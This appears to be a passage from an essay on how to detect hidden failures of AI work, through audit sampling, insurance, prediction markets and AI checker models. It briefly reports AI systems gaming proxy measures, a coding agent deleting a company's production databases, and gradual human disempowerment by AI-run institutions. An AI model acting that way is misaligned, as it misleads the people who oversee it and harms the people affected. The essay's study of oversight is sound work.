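A third objection was that AI has many weaknesses, such as needing large amounts of data, and it isn't obvious why poor measurement should matter most. The reply was that AI systems would probably overcome most of the other weaknesses. Poor measurement can also go unnoticed, because a system that pursues the wrong measure can score very well on the company's own tests, while one that lacks data often performs badly on them.

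### The hollow economy

Catalini and colleagues expect hidden failures to build up across the whole economy. They call AI work that looks useful but doesn't do what people intended a "Trojan Horse" externality, because much of the harm falls on people other than the company that uses it. Its size is

X = (1 − τ) × (1 − s) × L

- L is the total amount of work that AI agents do.
- s is the share that people can afford to verify.
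- τ measures how closely the agents follow human intentions, from 0 (not at all) to 1 (perfectly).

If agents do 1,000 units of work, people can verify 60% of it, and τ is 0.9, then X is 0.1 × 0.4 × 1,000 = 40. If verification falls to 40% and τ to 0.7, X rises to 180 for the same amount of work. X would be zero if the agents followed people's intentions perfectly, so unverified work isn't harmful in itself.

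This work uses electricity, equipment and money, so Catalini and colleagues subtract X from what is left for people to consume or invest, although official output figures may count it as production. In their "hollow economy", output grows quickly while people get less and less that is useful to them.

However, they don't expect this to stay hidden. They predict that the weaknesses unverified work leaves in software, finance and infrastructure will usually end in a sudden shock. In other words, they treat most of X as a stock loss. This makes sense for some of their examples, such as an AI-run hedge fund that earns steady profits by taking a small risk of ruin. It makes less sense for the AI tutor, because no one may ever find out that a student learned less than she could have.

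Their historical examples are the flash crash of 2010, Zillow's losses on houses and the failure of the Texas power grid in 2021. Each ended in a market price or a power cut that nobody could ignore. They are good evidence that hidden weaknesses can end in a shock when an activity has such a signal, but they aren't evidence of what happens when it has none.

### Physical needs, complaints and rivals

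A more hopeful argument is that failures eventually become visible. People need food and shelter, they complain when they are treated badly, and rivals take advantage of mistakes. Kulveit and colleagues accept that this has worked in the past, but doubt it will keep working if AI replaces people in most jobs.

Kulveit and colleagues argue that economies and governments have served people reasonably well partly because they needed people. In the United States, pay for work makes up about 60% of the economy. Governments have needed taxpayers, soldiers and officials, and even dictators have had to worry about revolts. Systems that failed to meet basic human needs eventually collapsed. Kulveit and colleagues cite states that live on oil revenue as an example of how governments can become less responsive when they depend less on their citizens' taxes. If AI systems did most of the work and paid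 most of the tax, every government might be in a similar position.

"Gradual Disempowerment" describes a mild and a severe form of people losing influence to AI. In the severe form, people can't afford basic necessities because AI-run businesses outbid them for land and energy. This failure would be permanent if people no longer had the power to reverse it, but it wouldn't be invisible, because people would notice that they couldn't afford food. In the mild form, people live well and may even grow richer while their influence over the economy and government shrinks. Economic growth could hide that loss for a long time.

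Some people may not regard the mild form as a failure. In the debate over Christiano's scenario, one researcher imagined a future in which everyone lives better than today but has little control over what happens next. He still considered it an enormous loss, because people would have given up most of what the future could offer. When he had raised this earlier in a group of about six people interested in AI safety, the others all pictured daily life as worse than today's. Missed possibilities are particularly easy to overlook, since people can't compare their lives with a future that never happened.

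Jedlička (2026) objects in *Why do we need social singularity?* that gradual scenarios include the forces that make matters worse and leave out the ones that push back. English textile workers smashed power looms in 1811 and 1812, and farm workers destroyed threshing machines in the 1830s. More recently, the Writers Guild of America has demanded protection against AI. Jedlička thinks people are unlikely to slide smoothly into powerlessness without at least attempting a serious revolt.

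This is a strong objection to any scenario in which people lose their jobs and do nothing. But the textile workers knew exactly what they had lost, while people who would have earned more in a better-run economy see no specific loss or cause to protest against. Protesters can also choose the wrong target. Jedlička notes that when a company cuts jobs, the public's view of who is to blame may matter more than the real cause. A protest could therefore shut down a sound AI system and leave a faulty one running. Kulveit and colleagues add that governments with AI-run police and surveillance might be able to stop protests before they grow.

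Failures to meet physical needs are harder to hide. If an AI system runs a waterworks badly, people fall ill, whatever the system reports. This exposes failures that cross some physical limit, such as contaminated water or an empty grain store, but not the failure of a school that teaches adequately when it could have taught far better.

Rivals can expose that kind of failure if they do things differently and get visibly better results. Jedlička expects the European Union, China and the United States to adopt AI at different speeds and under different rules, which would leave some useful comparisons. But if caution costs money now and its benefits are hard to see, competition may remove the organisations that could have served as a comparison. Christiano expected countries that slowed down to fall behind economically and militarily, and Kulveit and colleagues expect organisations that keep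 people in charge to lose to those that don't.

Even a very large loss could escape all three of these checks. Suppose AI systems direct most of the world's investment, and incomes grow by 3% a year when better decisions would have produced 4%. After 30 years, incomes are 2.4 times their starting level instead of 3.2 times, or about a quarter lower than they could have been, yet nobody is hungry and few people have a reason to complain. If one country had grown at 4%, economists elsewhere would ask how it did so, but if every country had relied on the same AI systems, there would be no faster-growing country to compare with and 3% would look normal.

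## Can an error signal be built where none exists?

If every country relied on the same AI systems, someone would have to create a comparison on purpose, perhaps by keeping AI out of one region's investment decisions. Few governments would try that, but an organisation can create an error signal more easily. It can check a random sample of decisions, decide a few cases against the system's advice, insure against failures, or let people bet on what experts will later conclude. Many organisations also hope that a second AI system can check the first.

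### How many cases to check

Suppose a benefits office uses AI to decide claims. An expert re-examines 300 of them, picked at random, and finds no mistakes. If the true error rate were 1%, the chance of 300 clean cases would be

0.99^300 ≈ 0.05

So the office can say with 95% confidence that the error rate is below about 1%. The same reasoning for other sample sizes gives the rule of three:

upper bound on the error rate ≈ 3 ÷ number of clean cases

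The 3 is −ln(0.05), or 2.996, rounded. The exact requirement for a bound below 0.1% is 2,995 clean cases, according to *Two Conformal Constructions for Adaptive Within-Document AI-Text Screening* (2026).

| Bound on the error rate | Clean cases needed | If the auditor misses half of all errors |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 29 | 59 |
| 1% | 299 | 598 |
| 0.1% | 2,995 | 5,990 |
| 1 in 100,000 | About 300,000 | About 600,000 |

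An auditor who misses half of all errors finds errors in only 0.5% of cases when the true rate is 1%, so she needs about twice as many clean cases to rule out that rate as an auditor who misses none. This assumes that she is equally likely to miss every error. If half of the errors are of a kind she never recognises, a clean audit puts no limit on how common those errors are, however many cases she checks. The office can estimate how many errors she misses by planting some in the cases she audits.

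An office with several AI systems needs a larger sample from each. By the method in *Finite-Sample Coverage Audits for High-Recall Candidate Generation* (2026), to be 95% confident that ten systems all have error rates of at most 10%, the office needs 51 error-free cases from each, instead of the 29 it would need for a single system.

A manager can also spoil an audit by repeating it until it passes. If the true error rate is 1% and each batch has 300 items, she has about a 63% chance of getting a batch with no errors within 20 attempts.

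*Controlling the Probability of Unknown Unknowns in Pre-Deployment Testing of AI Systems* (Li, Hays and colleagues, 2026) offers an upper bound on the chance that the next case will fail in a way nobody has seen before. The bound covers only new kinds of failure because developers can often fix or prepare for the ones they already know. It stays valid however often a developer looks at the results. A cheap AI judge can label many of the cases, but some still need a true label. The bound doesn't measure how much harm a new kind of failure would do.

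Checking cases purely at random is also expensive. To let at most 10% of errors escape, an office would have to audit 90% of its claims. Gibbs, Tibshirani and colleagues (2026), in *Reliable AI-Assisted Decisions via Selective Auditing*, reduce the work by auditing every case in which the system's confidence falls below a threshold, plus a small random share of the rest. After each error the auditor finds, the threshold moves by

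step size × (1 − p − 0.10) ÷ p

where p was the chance of auditing that case and 0.10 is the share of errors allowed to escape. If the office spot-checks 5% of the confident cases, an error found there raises the threshold by 17 steps, because it probably stands for about 19 others that nobody checked. An error in a case the office was certain to audit lowers the threshold by a tenth of a step.

In tests on safety screening, interview analysis and data labelling, the share of errors that escaped was usually close to the target, and auditors did less work than under random checking. But the guarantee is weak when errors are rare. With a step size of 0.05, the expected share that escapes is within 1 percentage point of the target after 4,000 errors, but after 40 errors the guarantee sets no limit on that share. For rare errors, Gibbs and colleagues offer another version that limits unaudited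 errors as a share of all decisions. Both versions assume that the auditor is never wrong.

### Deciding against the system on purpose

An expert can often tell from the file whether a benefit claim was valid, but can't tell from an application how a rejected candidate would have done the job. To find out, the employer has to hire some of the people its system would reject.

Suppose a large employer's system rejects 4,950 applicants, and the employer hires 50 of them at random. If 5 turn out to be excellent, the best estimate is that 10% of the rejected applicants, or 495 people, would have been excellent. The 95% confidence interval runs from about 3% to 22%, or roughly 160 to 1,080 people, and even the lower figure might be worth knowing.

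If each exception costs the employer $10,000 more than an ordinary hire, an experiment with 50 exceptions costs $500,000. Interviewing those 50 applicants instead would be cheaper, but the employer would get an interviewer's opinion rather than the outcome. Hiring only applicants who narrowly failed would probably cost less per person, but the employer would learn little about those the system ranked lowest.

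The ethical limits depend on who bears the risk. An applicant who gets a job after she would normally have been rejected usually benefits, though someone else may lose the place. A borrower who gets a loan she can't repay may be worse off than if the lender had refused her. Releasing a dangerous defendant puts other people at risk. Medical researchers deal with similar problems through independent oversight, rules for stopping early, as the heart-drug trial did when too many patients died, and consent, but a court can't easily ask a defendant's possible victims for consent.

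An organisation can instead keep a comparison group by sending a random share of its cases to human staff. Suppose a company serves 100,000 customers a year, and each costs $1 to serve with AI or $20 with staff. Sending 5% of them to staff raises the total cost from $100,000 to $195,000. If 5% of the customers served by staff leave within a year, compared with 6% of those served by AI, the company can be fairly confident that the difference isn't due to chance. It might take centuries to detect a loss of that size from total profit alone.

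The comparison group also keeps some staff in practice. The comparison works only if those staff don't quietly use the same AI system and there is an outcome to compare. Once the company knows which group gets better service, keeping the other group at the same size becomes harder to justify.

### Making someone pay for failures

Suppose a check costs a company $2 per decision and prevents an average of $5 of harm to other people. If the company has to pay for all the harm, it will check. If it expects to pay for only 30%, the $2 check saves it only $1.50, so it won't. Catalini and colleagues therefore favour strict liability and compulsory insurance. They expect some companies to sell AI work with a guarantee against failure, but only a company that can check the work cheaply could profit from this.

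Insurance turns a possible future loss into a premium due this year. If safer systems get lower premiums, a company has a reason to fix its system before anything goes wrong. *AI Governance through Markets* (Tomei, Jain and Franklin, 2025) cites cyber insurance as a precedent, because insurers can raise premiums or refuse cover for companies with poor security.

An insurer needs a record of losses to set such a premium. If it covers 1,000 companies and pays 20 claims of $100,000 in a typical year, it has to charge each company at least $2,000. If it has instead covered only 100 companies for one year and received no claims, the chance of a claim could be as high as 3% a year, by the rule of three. If a claim might cost $10 million, the expected cost per company could be up to $300,000.

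Many insurers are responding by excluding AI from coverage. In January 2026 ISO, which writes standard wording for much of the American market, published optional exclusions for harm arising from generative AI. National Law Review's *Insurance When AI Agents Are the Decision-Makers* describes a broader exclusion from the insurer Berkley, covering claims tied to any actual or alleged use of AI. AIG asked regulators for permission to exclude AI but said it had no immediate plans to do so, according to AI Central's *The coverage gap*. Jones Day's *“A-Eye” On Coverage* (2026) notes that many traditional policies still cover losses caused by AI.

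Cyber insurers have moved in the opposite direction and now often cover AI explicitly, but Infosecurity Magazine's *When AI Causes the Loss, Which Insurance Policy Actually Pays?* warns that a $5 million policy might pay only $500,000 on an AI claim. It might pay nothing if there was no intruder. There was none in April 2026, when a coding agent used valid credentials to delete the production databases of the company PocketOS in nine seconds.

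Specialist insurance is also available, but not on the scale that the largest AI companies want. Munich Re covers errors by AI models up to $50 million, according to Hindustan Times' *AI runs into its next big obstacle*. Insurers often price such policies from simulated tests. An outsider then examines the system, but the premium reflects the failures that the testers thought to simulate.

Shared models create another problem for insurers. Kevin Kalinich of the insurance broker Aon said that insurers could absorb a loss of $400 million or $500 million from one company but would struggle with thousands of simultaneous claims caused by a fault in one widely used model. Insurers rely on most of their customers not having losses at the same time.

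Even with better data, insurance wouldn't work for every kind of harm. An applicant who doesn't know that a system wrongly rejected her will never make a claim, so the employer's insurer records no loss and has no reason to raise the premium. An audit could help if the law required the employer to tell the people affected about the mistakes the audit found. Some would then make claims, and the insurer could use those losses to set the premium.

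### Betting on a later review

Experts can sometimes judge a decision better after a few years, and a prediction market could price their expected verdict today. Suppose an AI system drafts 1,000 policy papers, and a panel will judge each one in two years. For each paper, traders can buy a contract that pays $1 if the panel finds a serious mistake. A price of $0.30 would give an official reason to re-examine the paper before acting on it.

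At $10,000 per review, it would cost $10 million for the panel to review every paper. The organisers can instead draw 50 papers at random after two years, have the panel review only those for $500,000, and refund the bets on the rest. Traders don't know in advance which papers the panel will review, so they have a reason to price all of them carefully.

It isn't a strong reason, though. Suppose a trader thinks the chance of a mistake is 30% and the contract costs $0.10. She expects to gain $0.20 if the panel reviews the paper, but there is only a 5% chance of that, so her expected profit is 1 cent per contract. If reading the paper takes $100 worth of her time, she has to buy 10,000 contracts to break even, and tie up $1,000 for two years. Her purchases would also push up the price. The organisers would probably have to subsidise the market.

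The market predicts the panel's verdict, which may be wrong. If the experts share the AI system's mistaken assumption, a trader who notices the mistake will lose money by betting against it. Traders with a lot at stake may also try to influence the panel.

### Do AI checkers make the same mistakes?

A second AI system would be much cheaper than a panel of experts. Catalini and colleagues warn that it can create false confidence if it has the same blind spots as the first. What matters is how many of the first system's missed errors the second one catches, which *Who Audits Whom, on What Substrate, with What Evidence?* (2026) expresses as

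1 − (chance that both miss an error ÷ chance that the first misses it)

If two systems each miss 20% of errors and their misses are independent, 4% of errors get past both, so the second system catches 80% of what the first missed. If 15% get past both, the second catches only 25%.

Language models tend to make the same mistakes. In *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025) compared how 71 models answered 14,042 multiple-choice questions. When two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong answer about 60% of the time, compared with 33% if they had picked wrong answers at random. This may be partly because some wrong answers are more tempting than others. But more accurate models also had more similar errors, even when different companies had built them.

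Taking a vote among models doesn't necessarily help. In a test described in *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), the majority answer of 15 models was right 84.3% of the time, while the best single model was right 90.5% of the time. For 98.4% of the questions, at least one model had the right answer, but the vote often failed to pick it out.

Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026), in *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, asked models to choose the better of two responses and calculated how many independent judges each group of models was equivalent to. They used the same formula that shows how little a crowd of traders adds when its errors are correlated. The open-weight models in the table, which anyone can download, are small.

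| Judges | Average accuracy | Error correlation | Worth this many independent judges | Accuracy of majority vote |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Five open-weight models | 66% | 0.20 | 2.8 | 70.5% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5 | 92% | 0.56 | 1.4 | 93.3% |
| Those three and three Gemini models | 89% | 0.44 | 1.9 | 90.0% |
| All eleven | 78% | 0.19 | 3.8 | 91.5% |

Adding the open-weight models to the six leading ones doubled the amount of independent evidence, but their combined vote was still less accurate than a vote of GPT, Claude and Grok alone. Independence isn't enough by itself, since a judge that guesses at random also makes independent errors. Using models from different companies made little difference to how correlated their errors were. The average correlation was 0.42 between leading models from different companies and 0.40 among Google's Gemini models.

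Differences in how models write may be a better guide to whether they fail together. Tieman and Markou (2026), in *Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models*, measured how well a compression program could use one model's text to shorten another's. Among 38 models, the pairs that differed most on this measure had about half as much shared failure beyond chance as the most similar pairs. Differences in the meaning of the models' answers didn't predict shared failure.

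The best argument for a second model is that it can help without being fully independent. Song (2026), in *When Does a Second Model Help?*, planted 150 errors in 30 pieces of code and writing, apparently all produced by Claude Opus 4.6. Two reviews by Claude caught 42.7% of the errors, while one by Claude and one by GPT-5.4 caught 56.7%. But the mixed pair wasn't significantly better than two reviews by GPT-5.4, so GPT-5.4 may have been the better reviewer. Song also excluded some records of doubtful origin.

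Checkers that use different methods may help more. *Theoria* (2026) compares a system that checks reasoning step by step with two AI judges that assess the whole argument. On 13 of the 15 problems where any of the three went wrong, at least one of the others was right.

If a mixed pair catches 57% of real errors, the same share as of planted ones, an office that relies on it needs about 530 clean cases, rather than 300, to bound the error rate at 1%. The office would do better to use the second system to choose cases for people to audit, and to have people spot-check a random share of the cases that both systems approve. The spot checks can reveal errors that both systems make, as long as the auditors don't make them too.

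An error in the instructions is harder to catch. *Builder, Defender, Breaker* (2026) notes that however many models check a piece of software, they all compare it with a specification they can't question. Robodebt's software could have passed such a check, because it averaged people's incomes exactly as officials intended.

### Where a signal would still be missing

The table compares all five methods with the properties that make a financial error signal useful.

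| Method | Does the person judging pay for being wrong? | Can the manager block it? | Does it have a date? | Is it in the same unit as the goal? | Does it force action? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random audit | Rarely | Not if an outsider picks the cases | Yes, if someone fixes a schedule | No, it counts errors | Only under a rule set in advance |
| Deliberate exceptions | The outcome does the judging | Yes, by ending the experiment | When the outcome arrives | Often, as with repaid loans | No |
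| Insurance | Yes, the insurer | Yes, unless cover is compulsory | Yes, at renewal | Yes, for harm that leads to claims | Yes, the premium is due |
| Market on a later review | Traders do, the panel usually doesn't | Not if an outsider runs it | Yes | No, it gives a probability | No |
| AI checker | No | Yes, by choosing another checker | Yes, often within seconds | No | Only if it can stop the decision |

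A benefits office that saves money when it wrongly refuses claims has little reason to look for those errors. An audit would probably need a legal requirement, an outsider to pick the cases, and a rule fixed in advance, such as suspending the system if the error rate exceeds 2%.

With such rules, audits could provide a signal for benefit decisions, compliance review and the factual side of content moderation. Deliberate exceptions could do the same for hiring. A comparison group could show whether AI advice helps clients on average, though not whether it helped any particular client.

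Much of policy drafting would still lack an error signal. A government can test a subsidy in randomly chosen districts, but a treaty applies to the whole country, which leaves no comparison group. A later panel can say whether the treaty went badly, but not what a different treaty would have achieved. Research has a similar gap, because auditors can't sample questions that were never asked. Content moderation would also lack a signal wherever people disagree about what a rule means.

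Audits would also miss very rare failures. If a system makes 10,000 decisions a year, it would take 30 years of auditing every decision and finding no errors to support the claim that its error rate is at most one in 100,000. Its owner would almost certainly have replaced it long before then, and the count would have to start again.
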